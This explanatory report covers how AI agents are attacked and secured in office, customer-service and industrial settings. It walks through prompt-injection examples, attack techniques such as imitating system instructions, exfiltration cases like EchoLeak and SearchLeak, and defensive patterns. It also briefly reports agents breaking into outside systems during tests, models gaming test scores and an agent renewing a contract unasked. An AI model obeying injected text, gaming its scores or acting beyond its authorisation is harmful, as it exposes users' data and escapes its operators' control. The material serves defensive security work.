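# How security requirements differ for internal, customer-facing and industrial AI agents

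## What are the three settings, and what does a threat model of an agent contain?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with some freedom over the steps. Organisations run agents in at least three settings. An internal agent works for an organisation's own staff and has access to its mail, files and business systems. A customer-facing agent answers people outside the organisation, whose identity often has not been verified. An industrial agent reads from, advises on or acts upon operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes such as water treatment or a packaging line. The same model can be used in all three, but the settings differ in who can get a message to it and what damage it can do, so a design that is safe enough in an office may be dangerous in a plant.

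### The parts of an agent

An agent can act, while a chatbot only produces text. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five agencies from four other countries in May 2026. The paper describes an agent built on a language model as containing the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

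The model is a program that predicts how a text continues. The organisation writes the model's instructions in advance, stating what the agent is for and what it must not do. Tools are functions that the model can request, such as searching a mailbox or refunding an order. Memory holds notes from earlier steps or earlier conversations. Credentials are the keys and tokens that give the agent access to other systems. Ordinary software called the harness connects these parts. It runs on a laptop or server, in an environment that engineers call the runtime.

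A task runs as a loop. The harness combines the instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into one long text and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a reply to the user or a request to use a tool. If it outputs a tool request, the harness makes the call with the stored credential, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Only the software around the model can open a file or move money, so an organisation can block those actions there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the machine it runs on.

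In an example from OpenAI, an employee, conventional software and an agent are each processing invoices when a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The employee sees that renewing it would be a new commitment and asks someone. Conventional software stops because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that a lapse would hold up the invoices and try to pay for the renewal. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. Agent security has to cover mistakes like this, which involve no attacker, as well as attacks.

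### One deployment in each setting

An employee might ask a staff assistant to find the latest contract with a supplier, compare it with last year's and draft a reply to the supplier's lawyer. To do this, the assistant must search mail, open shared folders and perhaps send messages. It can use the employee's access rights or its own account, and organisations tend to grant broad permissions. ASD's ACSC gives two examples of overly broad permissions: an email assistant that can write to any inbox, and a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings rather than just those of the person asking.

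When a customer tells an online shop's support agent over chat that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the returns policy and issues a refund. The agent has credentials for the order database and the payment system, but the customer may have provided only an order number. Some companies split the work among several agents. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC, one agent sorts support tickets and fetches account data while others handle billing and refunds.

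A maintenance agent reads plant data, such as the vibration and temperature of pumps, and recommends when to take a pump out of service. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, includes a system of this kind, which has read-only access to plant data and recommends equipment downtime. An agent built on a language model could also read the manuals and technicians' notes and draft the work order. The agent does not operate equipment itself, but its recommendations reach people who do.

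### Inside a plant

A control loop can keep a water tank half full. A sensor measures the water level. A controller compares the measurement with the set point, the level the engineers want, and sends a command to an actuator, in this case a valve that lets in more or less water. One cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and other equipment. Operators watch the process and can change set points on screens called human-machine interfaces.

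Plants with dangerous processes may also have a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a safety limit. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary controls so that a failure in those controls could not disable it, though some modern designs let the two communicate.

Engineers map a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment by its distance from the physical process. CISA describes the levels roughly as follows.

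| Level | What sits there | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Sensors, actuators |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLCs, and remote terminal units for distant sites |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Operator screens; control-room systems that gather readings from many controllers |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Software that manages production; historians, which are databases of past readings |
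| 4 and 5 | Business networks | The IT systems of the company |

CISA places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, so a maintenance agent like the one described above would usually work on a copy of the historian's data outside the industrial network.

Information security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means that only people who should see data can see it, integrity means that nobody alters it improperly, and availability means that data and systems are usable when people need them. For office IT, NIST gives top priority to the confidentiality and integrity of data. For operational technology (OT), it puts integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, and safety above everything. Safety here means functional safety, in which equipment must act correctly to protect people and property from physical harm.

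At an industrial plant, a leaked list of tank levels may do little harm, but a false level on an operator's screen can lead the operator to open the wrong valve. Plants often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, whereas an office can restart a server at lunchtime. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Even a password prompt can be a bad idea if an operator has to get past it to use an emergency stop.

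That ranking is a rule of thumb, however. Safety and availability can conflict, since a safety instrumented system often protects people by shutting the process down. Confidentiality also matters in a plant. CISA warns that an attacker can use centrally collected plant data to prepare a more targeted attack on the equipment, and a maintenance agent may need such a collection. NIST has begun revising its guide with the *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), so the details may change.

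### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and least privilege

The agent's loop combines the organisation's instructions, the user's request and the contents of files into a single text. This allows prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text to the agent. For example, a customer tells the support agent that it is now in test mode and must grant every refund. The model treats this as a change in its instructions and grants the refund.

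The injection is indirect if the agent reads it in a document, message or tool result, in which case the attacker needs no access to the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may treat that line as an instruction, even though it is part of the CV being assessed.

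The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Databases can prevent this by keeping commands and data separate. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the previous ones, regardless of who wrote them, and David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely preventable. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

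A confused deputy is a trusted program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the bills because it had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not.

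Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority rather than its code, which was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the permission. The compiler acted partly for the user and partly for the company, and had no way to specify which authority to use for which file.

Agents are vulnerable to the same trick, and attackers can now carry it out in plain language. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has permission to write almost anywhere on a company's devices. An insider who isn't in the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs.

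Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access that its task needs. The principle dates to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, a calendar agent that books meetings for one employee can access only that employee's calendar. If an attacker injects an instruction to retrieve the director's appointments, the agent cannot do so because it has no access to the director's calendar.

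Hardy's story also illustrates a limit of least privilege. The principle would have protected the bills, because the compiler needed to write only its statistics file, but a user could still have overwritten the statistics by naming that file for the debugging output. Similarly, if a support agent has permission only to issue refunds, an attacker can still try to control where the refunds go. Any useful agent keeps some authority, and an organisation has to work out how much harm that authority allows.

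### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes what an organisation protects, from whom, how an attack could arrive, and what harm could follow. For an agent, OpenAI recommends connecting the authorised task with the inputs that can influence the agent and the authority it can exercise. The threat model should also list the controls and the responsible person for each serious effect, and the changes that should prompt a new review. These changes include new tools and new functions in existing tools, since an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write.

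Prompt injection is one of eight classes of attack or failure that OpenAI suggests testing. The others include stolen or excessive authority, a compromised third-party component, harmful text that persists in memory, runaway execution, and tampering with the logs. Testers trace the path from untrusted text to an effect that matters, then find the independent boundary that limits the effect. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent may follow these instructions. But the repository's own rules block unsafe changes, and the agent is authorized to propose a fix but not to merge it, so the damage is limited to wasted time or a bad proposal.

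OpenAI offers three terms for comparing deployments. An agent's reachable surface, or reach, is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send to. Its blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the enforced controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can produce before another independent decision is necessary. These terms come from a company that sells agents, and none of them yields a number, but they direct attention to what an agent could do when something goes wrong rather than how well it usually behaves.

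OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reach is wide because it reads sensitive records and prepares messages to outsiders. If an employee must approve every message, the agent cannot send a harmful reply on its own. But by then it has already read the records, and if it can send data another way, such as through a web request, the data can leave without approval. The blast radius therefore still includes disclosure.

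The word "enforced" matters in these definitions because injected text can override an agent's instructions. An instruction that forbids refunds above £50 therefore does not shrink the blast radius, but a £50 limit in the payment system does. Even with that limit, if the agent can issue refunds without sign-off and nothing caps their number, an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it a thousand times. The maximum completed effect is then £50,000, with no independent decision along the way.

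### Six questions for every setting

These ideas lead to six questions that apply equally to an office, a shop and a plant.

1. **Who can address the agent?** This covers everyone who can type to it, and whether they must first prove who they are. It sets the number of people who can attempt a direct injection.
2. **Whose content does it read?** Anyone who can write into a mailbox, web page, ticket or log that the agent reads can attempt an indirect one.
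3. **Whose authority does it use?** An agent may act with the rights of the person asking, with a standing account of its own, or with a mixture like that of Hardy's compiler.
4. **What can it change?** Records, payments and set points belong here, and so do messages that go out in the organisation's name. Reading counts too wherever the data can leave.
5. **How fast does the harm come, and how far can anyone reverse it?** Speed determines whether a person could step in at all, and reversibility whether it is enough to notice afterwards.
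6. **Who can stop it?** OpenAI separates stopping an agent from revoking its authority. Ending a task may leave a valid token in the hands of another service, and cancelling a credential does not halt work already under way. Whoever stops the agent needs to be able to do both, and has to know what the process or the people depending on it will do in its absence.

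## Why does every setting need limits outside the model?

Models cannot reliably tell the organisation's instructions from everyone else's text, which is largely why it matters who can address an agent and whose content it reads. To reduce this problem, the harness labels each part of the text as coming from the organisation, the user or a tool, and developers train the model to follow the organisation when the parts conflict. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an overview from an association of AI developers, lists these "instruction hierarchies" among the controls that some developers use. They help, but the model still has no built-in check on who may give it instructions. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*.

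Better labels would not solve the problem, because much legitimate content contains instructions. An employee who asks an assistant to deal with a ticket wants it to do what the ticket asks, within reason. Whether the agent should obey a given sentence depends on who wrote it and what the employee intended, and the sentence itself contains neither fact. Some successful injections read like routine office procedure, such as a note saying that company policy requires deleting a temporary file. A filter strict enough to catch that note would also block many legitimate ones.

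### How often attacks succeed

Much of the public evidence comes from a competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025). From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, let almost 2,000 people compete for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, without revealing which model was which. The agents used simulated tools in 44 simulated deployments, each of which had a forbidden outcome, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. Software judged the entries, and experts at the UK's AI Security Institute could settle appeals.

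Participants made about 1.8 million attack attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and indirect attacks 36.8%. The scenarios behind the two averages differed, so the ratio is only approximate. The higher rate for indirect attacks still matters for internal agents, because a staff login doesn't stop attacks that never go through it.

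The successful methods were often simple. Some participants wrote text that imitated the organisation's instructions or the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model seemed to have already approved the action. Others made the model act as if a new session had begun under different rules. Many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others.

Gray Swan and its partners then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attack per forbidden outcome, each model produced between 20% and 60% of the outcomes. With 10 to 100 attacks per outcome, most models produced nearly all of them.

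These figures do not predict how often an ordinary company's agent will fail, because the attackers were skilled and competing for prizes, the follow-up test used only attacks that had already worked, and the models date from early 2025. Whatever the exact rates, participants got each of the 22 models to produce every type of forbidden outcome tested on it, and larger or more capable models were not consistently harder to break. GPT-4.5, which Zou and colleagues put at ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not proportionally more robust.

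Adding a defence to the model may not close the gap. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence, tries something, looks at the result and adjusts. In the original tests of most of these defences, attack success rates were near zero, but those tests mostly relied on fixed lists of known attacks or on automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence.

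Some of the defences change the prompt, for example by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks on two of these succeeded as little as 1% of the time on a fixed test, but an automated search raised that to over 95%. Other defences retrain the model on known attacks, and the attack success rate against one of them rose from 2% to 96%. Filters that scan text for injections did slightly better, but the best of four still let through 71% of attacks. Another group of defences relies on a secret check. One of those failed 76% of the time against an attacker who had no knowledge of the check, and 95% of the time against one who did.

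Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing power and, for some filters, the filter's own confidence score. They tested whether the defences could be broken but did not measure how expensive that would be for a criminal. In a separate contest, more than 500 people with less information also succeeded. On a subset of the tests, they collectively broke every case, while the automated search broke 69%. A crowd has an advantage over a single program, so this result is weak evidence of what any one attacker could do. All 12 defences try to stop the model being fooled or to detect that it has been. None limits what a fooled agent can do, so the results are not evidence against designs that do.

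Training a model on more attacks also does not reliably make it more resistant to new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden, who retrained a small model separately on the output of two attack tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Up to 47.5% of new attacks succeeded against the model trained on the larger set, compared with up to 27.5% against the other. The test covered only 40 tasks, chosen because they were weak spots, though the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers suspect that the tools kept rewording a few tricks.

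### What the 2026 system cards add

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities and risks. Several cards now include prompt-injection results, and the best are far better than any in the 2025 competition. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which compares several developers' models on one benchmark of indirect attacks. VentureBeat reported the results for earlier Claude models by the kind of work the agent was doing.

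| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% over 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | – | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Shared benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
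| Claude Opus 5 | Shared benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Shared benchmark | – | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Shared benchmark | – | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |

On the shared benchmark, Opus 5 clearly improves on Opus 4.8, and results differ widely between developers. Most other comparisons in the table are unreliable. For example, Opus 4.8 looks more vulnerable in coding than the older Opus 4.6, but the two were tested against different attackers. A model that is almost immune to hijacking in one kind of work can also be easy to hijack in another, so a buyer needs the figure for the work the agent will do.

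The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real use, the result would be compatible with attacks succeeding about 2% of the time. The tests also used Anthropic's own software, so the result may not hold for another company's harness.

OpenAI's tests show a similar weakness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that failure rates were low for direct attacks and higher for attacks that came through tools or outside content. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives robustness scores of 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. If this second-hand account is right, nearly three in a hundred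 of the indirect attacks worked.

Developers choose which results to publish and under which conditions, so outside tests are a useful check. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers a tracker that Gray Swan runs and says it funds itself. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Gemini's figure broadly agrees with Anthropic's for Opus 5, but the two sources aren't fully independent, because Gray Swan also helped build the benchmark in Anthropic's card. That benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Nasr and colleagues warn against relying on a fixed set of attacks like this one.

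Some evidence suggests that new attacks still get through. PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark that attacks in office workflows succeeded against leading models from every provider, including a sibling of Gemini 4 Argon. PromptArmor has a product to sell, but its claim to have broken these models is easier to check than a claim that a model can't be broken.

The risk of a successful injection depends heavily on the model. For the best models it is now low on any single try, but it is not zero, and it rises with repeated attempts. Whether a 2% rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a successful injection can do. A recipe assistant that goes wrong that often is a nuisance, but an agent with access to a legal department's mailbox could expose a whole negotiation in one failure.

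### Harm without an attacker

Even a model that nobody could hijack would need external limits. OpenAI's invoice agent may try to renew a subscription to keep the invoices moving, even though it has read no malicious text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists the behaviour of uncompromised models as a security risk, separate from hostile input and planted backdoors. It gives the example of specification gaming, in which a model satisfies a goal as literally stated but defeats its purpose.

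In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

Resistance to injection is a poor predictor of this kind of behaviour. Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often models cheat to get a good score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, although other Google models had the best results against injection. The tests give models artificial scores to aim for, so an office agent may behave better.

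A limit outside the model works whatever causes the agent to go wrong. The £50 cap in the payment system holds whether an attacker asked for more, the model misread the order or a customer's sad story influenced its output. Withholding a permission from the agent or fitting a physical stop to a machine works the same way. That is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends controls outside the agent's reasoning that no change to its context can override, and advises against relying on detection alone.

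### Keeping three abilities apart

An agent is in serious danger of leaking private data if it has access to that data, reads untrusted content that could contain an attacker's text, and can communicate with the outside world. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Stealing the data requires all three conditions, so the trifecta offers a simple way to decide where limits should go.

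A stranger could send an email agent a message with hidden instructions to collect sensitive mail and forward it. To block this attack, the Frontier Model Forum suggests letting the agent process mail only from trusted senders, access only part of the inbox, or send only to approved recipients. Each limit still allows some uses, and which one interferes least with the agent's work depends on its job. A sales assistant that could not read mail from strangers would be useless, but it might work well with a list of approved recipients.

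Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Willison (2025) discusses in *New prompt injection papers*, turns this into a design rule. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive data or systems, and being able to change things or communicate outside. If the job needs all three, someone or something reliable has to supervise the agent. The rule is broader than the trifecta because it covers changes as well as leaks. For example, an attacker could steal money without extracting any data by persuading a shop's agent to send refunds to the wrong account.

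Both rules are valuable largely because they are easy to apply at a design meeting. They are less useful for judging when a team has done enough. An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm, as the invoice agent would if every document it read were genuine. It can also be hard to tell what counts as "untrusted", because a colleague's document may contain a paragraph pasted from a website. Supervision, in turn, depends on how attentive the supervisor is.

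The rules also prohibit much of what people want from agents. A staff assistant that reads incoming mail, searches company files and sends replies has all three properties. So does a support agent that takes messages from strangers, looks up orders and pays refunds. To keep such a product, a company has to divide these abilities between parts of the system so that the part that reads hostile text cannot act on it.

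### Patterns that divide the work

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to set such limits in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In all six, once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what narrower agents can do safely.

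The strictest pattern is the action-selector. The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service agent might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. Because the model does not read the order record, malicious text in the record cannot influence it, but the agent also cannot answer questions about the order.

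With context-minimisation, the system removes the user's message once it is no longer needed. Suppose a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds text meant to get a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software deletes the customer's message. The model then writes its answer from the search results alone, without seeing the text about the discount again.

Neither pattern suits an assistant that has to carry out several steps and use what it finds. In plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If an employee asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. An injection hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still change the text of the email, so the boss may receive a false schedule.

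Map-reduce is for large numbers of documents. For example, an agent might have to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Ordinary code collects the answers, and another model writes the email. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but its author could have achieved the same thing by sending a fake invoice. The file cannot make the agent read other files, because a yes or no answer cannot carry an instruction.

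The dual-model pattern is more flexible. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed it for personal assistants. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, ordinary software stores the address under a label and gives the privileged model only the label. The software fills in the real address when it makes the tool call.

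When a job is divided among several agents, there must be a rule about what may pass between them, because the division alone does not contain an injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) illustrates how an injection stored in a database can pass from the agent that runs the query to the agent that coordinates the work.

The remaining pattern, code-then-execute, has the model write a complete program for the task before any untrusted data comes in. The program can call tools and pass untrusted text to quarantined models.

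Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten cases and find that the best choice varies with the setting. For a customer service chatbot, they suggest the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns. For an email and calendar assistant, they suggest plan-then-execute, the dual-model pattern or code-then-execute, which all allow tasks with several steps. None of the ten cases involves industrial equipment, where an attacker could need only to falsify a reading used in an otherwise correct plan.

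### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a Google DeepMind system that uses code-then-execute and also checks where data comes from and where it goes. Willison had complained of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in the two and a half years before CaMeL appeared. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he wrote that it finally made progress.

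Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send last year's contract to the address in the supplier's latest email. The paper *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, and a TechSpot article describe the stages such a request would go through.

1. The privileged model receives the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that finds the email, extracts an address, fetches the contract and sends it.
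2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program reaches the email, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which extracts an address. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record its source and who may read it. It does the same for the contract.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the organisation's security policy. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the employee.

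Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox. The injection fails because the program has no such step and the privileged model never reads the email. A cleverer attacker would try to change the data instead of the program, by getting the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The dual-model pattern alone would then send the contract to that address. CaMeL's interpreter tracks that the address came from an outside email and that only certain people may read the contract, so it can block the call.

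CaMeL's protection depends on correct tags and a correct policy. If the policy allows anyone at the supplier to read the contract, an attacker with an account there can receive it. CaMeL also doesn't prevent false content, so a quarantined model that summarises a dishonest email may repeat its false claims. It doesn't prevent the privileged model from making a bad plan either. If that plan includes renewing a subscription, the model will write a valid program to do so, and only a policy on new commitments will block the renewal.

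*The Framing Gap* (2026) measured how a CaMeL-style separation affects an agent's security and usefulness. It tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with web pages that tried to make it leak a secret. The separation stopped all leaks in 210 trials across three kinds of attack, while an existing training-based defence still let rephrased attacks through. The agent still summarised nine out of ten harmless pages properly, but ten pages are very few, and summarising is an easy case because the plan does not depend on what the page says. *The Framing Gap* warns that the loss of completed tasks is substantially larger when the plan has to change with the content.

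CaMeL can also slow an agent down. *ToolFence* (2026) reran it on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office-type tasks for agents, and found it significantly slower than simple prompts or filters, partly because the model has to write a whole program instead of a brief tool request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* is more favourable. It describes the loss of usefulness on AgentDojo as "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

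### Are the limits worth what they cost?

People buy agents because they can cope with the unexpected, but most of these designs work by preventing them from doing so. An agent asked to investigate a failed server and fix whatever it finds cannot plan every step in advance, because what it reads in each log entry determines where it looks next. An assistant answering a customer's email may learn only from the email that it needs to check a delivery, a warranty and a previous complaint. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their patterns stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and the Frontier Model Forum says that fixed controls alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness. Since the best models resist 98% of attackers who get 15 tries, a manager could reasonably ask whether stopping the remaining 2% justifies making the product much less useful.

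An agent that searches public websites and writes a report for one person can plan freely, because it has no secrets to leak and nothing to break. But many business agents do a narrow job. For a kettle shop's support agent, a fixed list of a dozen actions may cover nearly everything customers ask for, and limiting the agent to that list removes abilities the company never meant to provide.

Alternatives to these designs also have drawbacks, which are easy to miss in tests without an attacker. PromptGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, discards any document it flags, including the information the user needed. In a test reported by Help Net Security, an agent behind PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of its real tasks during one kind of attack. Better training does less damage to usefulness. The researchers who ran that test built PIPETTE, which trains a model to check whether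 each action serves the user's request, and their retrained model completed slightly more harmless tasks than before. But attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of the hardest cases.

A company can sensibly let an agent work freely and apply strict limits where a mistake would do serious harm. An agent investigating a server can read logs and test theories inside an isolated copy of the system, then propose a repair that it has no authority to apply. A staff assistant can search and summarise freely, as long as anything it sends outside the company passes a check on the recipient and the data. These limits cost the agent some speed where they apply, but leave it flexible where flexibility is useful. This works less well for jobs that consist almost entirely of outside actions with serious consequences, such as negotiating and signing contracts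 by email. No known design lets an agent do such jobs freely and also guarantees security, so a company that wants that freedom has to accept the risk or keep a person in charge of signing.

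## How is an assistant for a company's own staff attacked, and how should it be built?

The company knows who is typing to a staff assistant because every user has signed in. But much of what the assistant reads comes from outsiders. Suppliers send invoices, strangers send email, and employees save web pages and forward documents they did not write. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can put text where the assistant may read it.

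The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre counts assistants connected to email, shared files, HR and finance among the higher-risk uses, because they can reach sensitive data and act on it. Some only search and draft, while others send messages, change records or pay bills. An assistant works either with the permissions of the employee who is asking or through its own account.

A leak can happen within seconds, and nobody can reverse it. A changed record is less serious if there is a backup. Stopping the assistant is fairly easy once someone notices a problem, since the IT department can switch it off and employees can go back to searching their own mail. If a vendor runs the assistant as a service, only the vendor can repair it. Under the division of responsibility OpenAI describes, the vendor secures the service and keeps its customers' data separate, while the company decides who may use the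 assistant, which data it can read and what it may do.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers an employee's questions using mail and files the employee has permission to open. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending the employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the case in *EchoLeak* from published material, without reproducing the attack.

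The attack was possible because Copilot retrieves messages and files that seem relevant to a question and gives them to the model together, so a stranger's email could end up beside confidential documents. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, instructions in the email could make the model put confidential details into its answer. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim does not have to click on anything.

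Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attack got the data out through Copilot's answer. The answer included an image whose web address contained the stolen details, and the employee's software passed them on when it automatically tried to load the image. Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier checked incoming text for injections, but it missed an email that read like a normal business request. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it did not recognise one way of writing them. Finally, the software could load images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from anywhere.

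The attack could expose anything that Copilot could read on the victim's behalf. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported it, and announced it in June. Customers did not have to install anything. EchoLeak showed that data could be stolen through a product that thousands of companies were using, but there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real victim.

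Willison (2025) recognised his lethal trifecta in EchoLeak: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The Aim researchers objected mainly to mixing the first two. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes their view that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Reddy and Gujral suggest that an assistant should answer from internal sources by default and use outside mail only when the employee asks for it. They argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if the assistant never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects.

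That would be a loss for some employees, such as a buyer who needs information from a supplier's email to find out whether a delivery will be late. Reddy and Gujral are also less confident elsewhere in the same paper. Their table of defences rates this separation as insufficient on its own against zero-click theft and gives better ratings to controls on where data can go. These ratings are theoretical, since they ran no tests. Still, it makes sense to use both defences, because each covers a case in which the other fails.

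### The same weakness in 2026

Microsoft repaired similar flaws in Copilot in 2026. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed in June. An attacker sent an employee a link to a genuine Microsoft site with a search request in it. When the employee clicked, Copilot carried out the request as if the employee had typed it. Requiring employees to sign in did not prevent this, because the attacker's request arrived through the employee's own session.

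Copilot then searched the victim's data and put what it found in an image address, much as in EchoLeak. Microsoft's software made such images harmless only after Copilot had finished writing the answer, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image by then. The request went to Bing, which was on the approved list, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server. An inbox can contain login codes and password-reset links that are still valid, so a thief could use a single stolen message to take over an account. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and reported no evidence of malicious use.

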